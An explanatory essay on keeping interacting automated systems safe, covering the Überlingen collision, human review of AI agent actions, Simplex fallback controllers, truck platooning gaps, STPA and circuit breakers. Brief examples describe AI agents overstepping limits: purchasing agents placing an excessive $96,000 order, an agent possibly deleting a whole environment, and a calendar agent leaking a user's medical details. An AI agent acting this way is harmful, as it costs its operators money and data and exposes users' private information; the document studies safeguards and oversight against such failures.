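The controller couldn't have known he was contradicting TCAS, because the system didn't send its advisories to the ground. He was also working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich. TCAS could reverse its advisories in some situations, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two were descending at nearly the same height, so TCAS didn't issue a reversal.

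### The rules before and after

Before the accident, the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) didn't clearly tell pilots what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. One document left the decision to the pilot's "best judgement". A technical annex warned against flying opposite to an advisory, and training guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow the advisory over a controller's instruction. The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to TCAS. BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed them among the causes of the accident.

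The Überlingen collision followed a warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan in similar circumstances. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) identifies the same two factors in both accidents: a controller's instruction conflicted with an ACAS advisory, and a crew flew opposite to the advisory. The Japanese report on the near-collision is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. That August, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked governments to act urgently.

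Under the revised rules in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not fly in the direction opposite to the advisory, and they must tell the controller as soon as they can. The revision kept the clause about best judgement.

The new rule works when crews follow it. Eurocontrol (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a case in which a controller's instructions contradicted the TCAS advisories in two aircraft. Both crews followed the advisories, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. But crews often don't comply. FlightGlobal reports on a later Eurocontrol study of 1,184 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Eight seconds in, pilots were following 38% of them correctly and doing the opposite of what another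 33% instructed. Most of the advisories were instructions to level off, which are less drastic than orders to climb or descend. The study couldn't establish how much the errors reduced safety.

### Where people do help

People restored service at Amazon, Cloudflare and on the ARPANET after the automatic systems failed. They had minutes or hours to work, and they could look at evidence from outside the failing program. The failures were also obvious, whereas a reviewer has to pick out one bad request among many that look normal.

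Human review before an action works best when the action is rare, can wait and would be hard to undo. Suppose 20 of the company's 10,000 daily decisions would delete live data or spend more than $10,000. A reviewer could give each one 15 minutes and finish in five hours. Fifteen minutes is long enough to look up the manufacturer's interval for the filters, or to ask whether an engineer wants Kiro to delete a whole environment. But the program that selects decisions for review could miss a dangerous one, and then nobody would review it.

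Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the automatic check for all his coding, but switches back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

### Approval, sampling, limits and stops

People can oversee machines without approving each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: people "in the loop" approve every decision, people "on the loop" watch and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance.

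| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Rare actions that can wait and are hard to undo | Attention falls as requests multiply |
| Sampling afterwards | Repeated errors that people can still correct | The action has already taken effect |
| Limits set in advance | Actions with a known safe range | Wrong actions within the range go ahead |
| Emergency stop | Failures that are visible and still growing | Someone has to notice, and stopping has to be safe |

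A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 daily decisions in 50 minutes. If a fault affects 2% of decisions, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the chance of finding the fault that day is still 63%. By then, about 200 wrong decisions have taken effect. A single disastrous decision has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

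A person can use their judgement to set a limit before there is any time pressure, and a machine can then apply that limit to every decision. The agents' $100,000 spending limit was too high to stop the $96,000 filter order, but a rule against ordering more than twice last year's quantity would have stopped it.

How well an emergency stop works depends on how quickly somebody uses it. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the requests began to surge, and then had to direct the cars to places where they could park. Waymo's new alert should shorten that delay.

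These methods work better together. Limits can be set so that most decisions go through automatically and a person approves the exceptions. Reviewing a daily sample then shows whether the limits are in the right place.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different answer from the machine's. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to begin a manoeuvre, which is enough to follow an instruction they have practised but not to work out which of two conflicting instructions is right. Rules and training have to establish which one to follow before the flight.

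The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine under review. The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft's lights, but at night they couldn't judge its height, and the controller told them it was at their two o'clock when it was at their ten. The signallers on the Cambrian lines compared a printed list with a screen that couldn't show the fault.

Authority means that a refusal takes effect and doesn't count against the person who made it. A reviewer whose manager measures only approvals per hour has little reason to refuse anything. Authority also has to be clear when two people or systems disagree. The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody acted on his objection.

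A company can test whether its reviewers catch dangerous requests by occasionally showing them harmless imitations, as Anthropic's study did. If the reviewers approve most of the imitations, the company needs to send them fewer requests or give them better evidence. Reminding them to pay attention is unlikely to be enough.

Finally, the reviewer needs a safe way to refuse. If someone refuses to let a program delete a table, the table stays intact and the program waits. But a car that waits for an answer at a junction where the traffic lights are out can block an ambulance, and two aircraft on a collision course can't wait at all.

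## How can a system stay safe when its partner is wrong?

Machines that rely on one another need a safe fallback, which is a limited mode of operation that stays safe without information from the partner machine. Two aircraft on a collision course need one immediately, and so does a truck driving close behind another when radio messages from the truck in front stop arriving. To design a safe fallback, engineers have to work out how far a machine can rely on its partner and still recover if the partner is wrong.

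### A simple controller behind a complex one

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Lui Sha, 2001) proposed a general method. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program goes first and may rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A verified checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

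Checking that a steering command is correct is often harder than checking that a list is sorted. For machines that control something physical, Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether a simple, verified controller could still recover after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. A decision module lets the complex controller issue any command, even a clumsy one, that keeps the system within the recoverable states. If a command would take the system outside them, the simple controller takes over.

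Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the simple controller is just a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

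### How close may a truck get?

Suppose two trucks are driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The follower's complex controller keeps a short gap to save fuel, and its simple controller only brakes. The switching boundary is the shortest gap from which braking still prevents a crash. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, take their formula from a safety model that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017:

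gap = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed and *t* the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to *a* until its brakes act, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The leader brakes no harder than *B*. The table uses made-up but plausible values.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower travels before its brakes act | 25 × 0.5 | 12.5 m |
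| It may be accelerating at 1 m/s² | 1 × 0.5² / 2 | 0.1 m |
| It brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 25.5² / 12 | 54.2 m |
| Leader brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 25² / 14 | −44.6 m |
| Shortest safe gap | | 22.2 m |

The decision module checks the gap only at intervals, so it can't switch at exactly 22.2 metres. A common solution is to shrink the safe region by the most that the situation can worsen between two checks. If the module checks every tenth of a second, adding 0.1 seconds to the reaction time does this and moves the boundary out to 25.2 metres.

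No error in the complex controller can now cause a crash, provided the braking figures used to calculate the boundary are correct. If a heavy load reduces the follower's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the boundary should be at 36 metres. If the leader can brake at 9.81 m/s², a limit that Reich and colleagues suggest engineers could justify from physics, it should be at 38 metres. Designing for the worst case is safe but uses up much of the road space that close following was meant to save.

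*Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) gives much shorter minimum gaps, 6.9 metres at 25 m/s and 9.7 metres at 35 m/s. Both are the distance a vehicle covers in 0.28 seconds, which is what the formula gives if the two vehicles brake equally well and the follower isn't accelerating. Earlier studies had used gaps as short as 2 metres at highway speeds, well below this minimum. The paper cites an average fuel saving of 13% for heavy trucks at 10 metres, so trucks can still save fuel at a safe gap.

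Trucks in a platoon can also agree on a common braking limit, and *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) includes a procedure for doing so. If the leader in the example limited its braking to 6 m/s², the boundary would fall from 25.2 metres to 17.7. The leader would then need 7.4 metres more to stop for an obstacle, so the space saved between the trucks would have to be added in front of the leader.

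### When the messages stop

With a working radio link, the follower starts braking half a second after the leader. Suppose that without the link, the follower's radar needs an extra second to detect that the leader is braking. The shortest safe gap then rises to about 56 metres, but the follower is only 25 metres behind the leader. Carrying on with radar alone therefore can't guarantee safety, because the follower is already too close when the link fails.

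The follower could instead treat a missing message as a sign that the leader is braking, and brake too. But radio messages are often lost, and a truck that brakes for each lost one disturbs everyone behind it. If the follower waits an extra 0.3 seconds for a message before it reacts, the smallest safe gap grows from 25 metres to 34. Designers who want the follower to tolerate lost messages have to set that larger gap before any message is lost.

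Mair and Althoff's protocol can be added to any platoon controller. It keeps the vehicles from colliding even if communication fails, and intervenes as rarely and gently as it can. They evaluated it on scenarios from a benchmark suite, which is weaker evidence than a road test. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes what physical testing can add. Engineers checked a robotic arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements. Monitors running alongside the software detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced, but tests on the physical arm exposed problems with requirements that had looked fine in simulation.

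The vehicles may disagree about whether they have fallen back. In an example from *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014), the second of three vehicles stops receiving messages from the third and operates as if it were now the last in the platoon. The third gets no notice of this and keeps following at platoon distance. Each vehicle's behaviour is reasonable given the messages it has, so a safe fallback for a group needs a rule for agreeing on when the fallback begins.

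The system also needs a rule for when the simple controller hands back control. If the complex controller resumes as soon as the gap is long enough, it may shorten the gap again and trigger another switch, much as AWS's health checks kept removing and restoring working equipment. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the simple controller in charge for a minimum time so that the system settles first.

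Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if the operating system crashes and takes the simple controller or the decision module with it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt or delay the simple part, and suggests putting the simple part on its own chip. Knowing which states are recoverable is a harder problem. A single formula can describe them for two trucks on a straight road, but not for most machines, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing the set of these states as the constraint on safe switching.

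### Guarantees with conditions attached

A truck designed for the worst possible leader has to keep a long gap behind every leader. Conditional safety certificates, which Schneider and Trapp developed, let the truck use better information when it is available. Each machine carries a software-readable list of guarantees and the conditions under which each one holds. When two machines meet, their software checks whether the guarantees of one satisfy the demands of the other.

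*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales, which can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. Tractors and balers come from many manufacturers, and nobody can test every pair, so the products on sale at the time worked only in combinations that the makers had analysed together. With conditional certificates, the baler would offer full automation if the tractor could give a strong enough guarantee against moving off by itself. With a weaker guarantee, it would offer full automation only in places where bystanders are unlikely, and otherwise a very restricted mode.

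Reich and colleagues apply the method to two trucks. The follower's software needs the leader's speed to calculate the leader's stopping distance. If the reported speed is too high, the calculated stopping distance is too long and the gap too short. The leader can measure its speed in two ways, from its wheels and from its engine. The conditions in the table come from Reich and colleagues, and the gaps continue the example above.

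| Working speed sources on the leader | Reported speed is too high by at most | Shortest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and engine | 2 km/h | 27.1 m |
| Engine only | 4 km/h | 29.0 m |
| Neither | No guarantee | No platooning |

When the wheel sensors fail, the leader withdraws its first guarantee and offers the second, and the follower drops back about two metres. Both levels also require that messages arrive within 300 milliseconds and that the follower can measure its own speed. Without the second level, the trucks would have to stop platooning whenever a wheel sensor failed.

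### Who vouches for the leader?

Schneider and colleagues want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue these certificates after a strict manual check of the evidence. These certifiers can confirm that a truck's speed data is accurate to 2 km/h if both sources are working. On the road, the follower relies on a monitor in the leader to detect whether both sources are working.

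A guarantee can be false even when its certificate is valid, because the monitor may wrongly report "sensor healthy", just as car A's software failed to detect that its position was 10 metres off. Reich and colleagues therefore require engineers to build the monitor with care that matches the danger. For a collision between trucks, that means the strictest of the car industry's four safety levels. The follower could also check the reported speed against its own radar.

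Someone must also be responsible for the result. Reich and colleagues assign that responsibility to the follower, because only the follower can make the platoon safe when the link is down. This is sensible engineering, but the follower's manufacturer may not want to be responsible for errors in a competitor's speed sensor. Schneider and colleagues also list uncertain or incomplete information at runtime as an unsolved problem.

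### Unsafe commands from working machines

These methods protect against dangers that engineers have already thought of. Nancy Leveson, who used the Mars Polar Lander to show that working components can cause an accident, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the others. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which part of the system controls which. They then go through every control action, meaning every command that one part can give another, and ask how it could do harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list four ways:

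- The controller doesn't give the command when it should.
- It gives the command when it shouldn't, or gives the wrong amount.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Whether a command is safe depends on the circumstances. Automatic braking, for example, is necessary when an aircraft lands but dangerous when it takes off. Each unsafe case becomes a rule, such as "the system must not brake during a normal take-off".

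The analysts then look for causes, and often find one in the controller's stored picture of the system, which is built from feedback. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) calls this picture the controller's beliefs. In the filter purchase, one agent planned the order and another placed it. The table applies STPA to the planner's instruction to buy filters.

| How the instruction becomes unsafe | Example | False belief behind it | Rule |
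|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Filters run out | There are 300 in the storeroom | Count the stock before deciding not to order |
| Wrong | 2,400 filters instead of 800 | The manufacturer recommends 30 days | Don't order on an estimate |
| Wrong time or order | The planner sends the order twice | The first order failed, since no confirmation came | Give each order a number and refuse repeats |
| Lasts too long | A monthly order continues after the building closes | The building is in use | Let standing orders expire |

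Only the second row describes what went wrong in the example. The other three came from going through the list, without waiting for an accident. None of them requires a component to break. In the third row, the purchasing agent may have done its job perfectly apart from losing a message.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that help engineers do hazard analysis. It identifies dangers that an analysis of the aircraft or the braking system would never reveal, such as a tool emailing its report with unresolved errors.

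Google has adopted STPA for its services, according to a USENIX article by its reliability engineers. BestHub, a secondary source, describes a 2021 case at Google in which a program that adjusts how much computing capacity a service may use received wrong usage figures and set the service's allowance far too low. The cut took effect only weeks later and caused a major outage. Anyone who had looked for the error during those weeks could have corrected it.

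### STPA against older methods

The handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Independent comparisons support part of this claim.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, the aircraft system involved at Überlingen. The students used STPA and two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces the effects of each component's failure.

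| Method | Average share of all safety requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most but took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. It still found slightly more per minute than FMEA. The students worked in three groups, so each method had only three results, one per system.

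In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. Half of the STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA results, but STPA also missed eight that FMEA identified. A different person carried out each analysis, which may explain some of the difference. STPA described causes in more detail, especially failures of communication between components. That is a good reason to use it for machines that act on one another's messages, preferably alongside an older method.

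### Keeping a failure in one place

Cloud companies, which rarely have a formula for a safe gap, limit damage by separating programs from one another. One way is to divide servers into failure zones that share as little as possible, so that a fault in one zone doesn't spread to the others. To keep the service running when a zone fails, the remaining zones need enough spare capacity to take over its traffic. With two zones, each has to be big enough for all the traffic, so the company buys twice the capacity it needs. With three zones it buys 1.5 times what it needs, and with ten about 1.1 times.

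Separate zones protect only against faults in parts they don't share. AWS ran its three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, but all three wrote to the same directory entry. SoftBank's switches in Tokyo and Osaka had the same certificate. Operators can also stage a release by updating one zone at a time.

A software circuit breaker works between two programs. Suppose an online shop's program requests figures from a stock service 100 times a second, and has 200 workers that each handle one request at a time. If the stock service stops responding and each request takes ten seconds to time out, all 200 workers are waiting after two seconds, and the whole shop stops even though only the stock figures are missing.

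After perhaps 20 failed calls in a row, a circuit breaker rejects further calls immediately. Some time later it lets one test call through, and normal traffic resumes only if that call succeeds. This also protects a recovering partner from the flood of repeated requests that kept AWS's server manager from catching up. It resembles a trading halt but cuts off only one partner.

Whether a circuit breaker works depends on details such as the length of the wait. With a ten-second wait, the shop's breaker would register its first failure eight seconds after the workers had run out. With a one-second wait, at most 100 workers would be tied up at once, and the breaker would open after about 1.2 seconds.

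A breaker reacts to errors and silence but not to wrong answers, so it would not have helped AWS's support site.

### When last known good data is dangerous

While the breaker is open, the shop can show customers the last stock figures it received. At worst, it sells an item it doesn't have and refunds the money.

The same approach could kill someone on the road. Suppose the follower truck relies on messages alone, and the last one gave the leader's speed as 25 m/s. The leader then brakes hard, and no message arrives for one second. If the follower's software assumes that the leader kept its speed for that second, it calculates a stopping point for the leader that is 25 metres too far ahead, which is about the whole gap between the trucks.

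Both programs use data that was correct when it arrived. Relying on old stock figures is harmless because even the worst possible change since then would do little harm, but a truck's speed can change enough in a second to cause a crash. A better rule for the following truck is to start from the leader's last known speed and assume that the leader has been braking as hard as it can ever since. The follower then drives more cautiously the longer it goes without an update.

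Outdated permissions and balances can be dangerous too. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $100,000 and lose contact with each other. Each last saw a balance of $100,000, and each places an order for $96,000. Each order is within the limit, but together they cost the company $192,000. If the company had given each agent its own $50,000 in advance, neither would have needed to know what the other had spent. With separate budgets, though, one agent may run out of money while the other has plenty left.

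### What is a safe region for an AI agent?

Failure zones and circuit breakers work for AI agents much as they do for other programs. A breaker can cut off two agents that would otherwise exchange messages for nine days, because it only has to count the messages. Sha's sorting example also applies to agents when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If an agent draws up a staff rota, a short program can check that every shift is covered and nobody works two shifts at once. If the new rota fails, the program can fall back on last month's.

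Simplex is harder to transfer to agents that send emails and edit databases. A truck's state consists of a few numbers, and physics limits how fast they change, but these agents have no equivalent of a stopping distance. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes judging instead whether each action is admissible under an organisation's policies and current evidence. Somebody still has to write those policies, which is also the difficulty with least privilege.

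Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, try to do this for one narrow task, in which an agent resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user enters a medical appointment, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email to a colleague reveals what the appointment is for, even though nobody attacked the agent. The researchers used STPA to derive two rules: private details must not go to people who aren't entitled to them, and the agent must email everyone invited after every change.

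One proposed safeguard is a program outside the agent that would check each action before it happens, so the agent couldn't ignore the rules. The program would block some actions, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. The researchers hadn't yet built it, but they tested the rules on a mathematical model by searching all sequences of actions up to a certain length. The search quickly found leaks of private information without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The program would depend on correct labels for what is private.

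The two rules can also conflict. If the agent moves the meeting and the program then blocks the email, the colleague turns up at the wrong time. Blocking an action is safe only if the steps already taken are safe on their own or the agent can undo them. The outside program should therefore confirm, before the meeting moves, that there is an email it would allow, so that the move leaves the calendar in a recoverable state.

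Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they consider precise safety requirements too hard to state for general-purpose ones. If a purchasing agent may order only listed parts, and no more than twice last year's quantity, a few lines of code can check whether it stays within its safe region. Nobody has written an equivalent check for an agent instructed to keep a building running.
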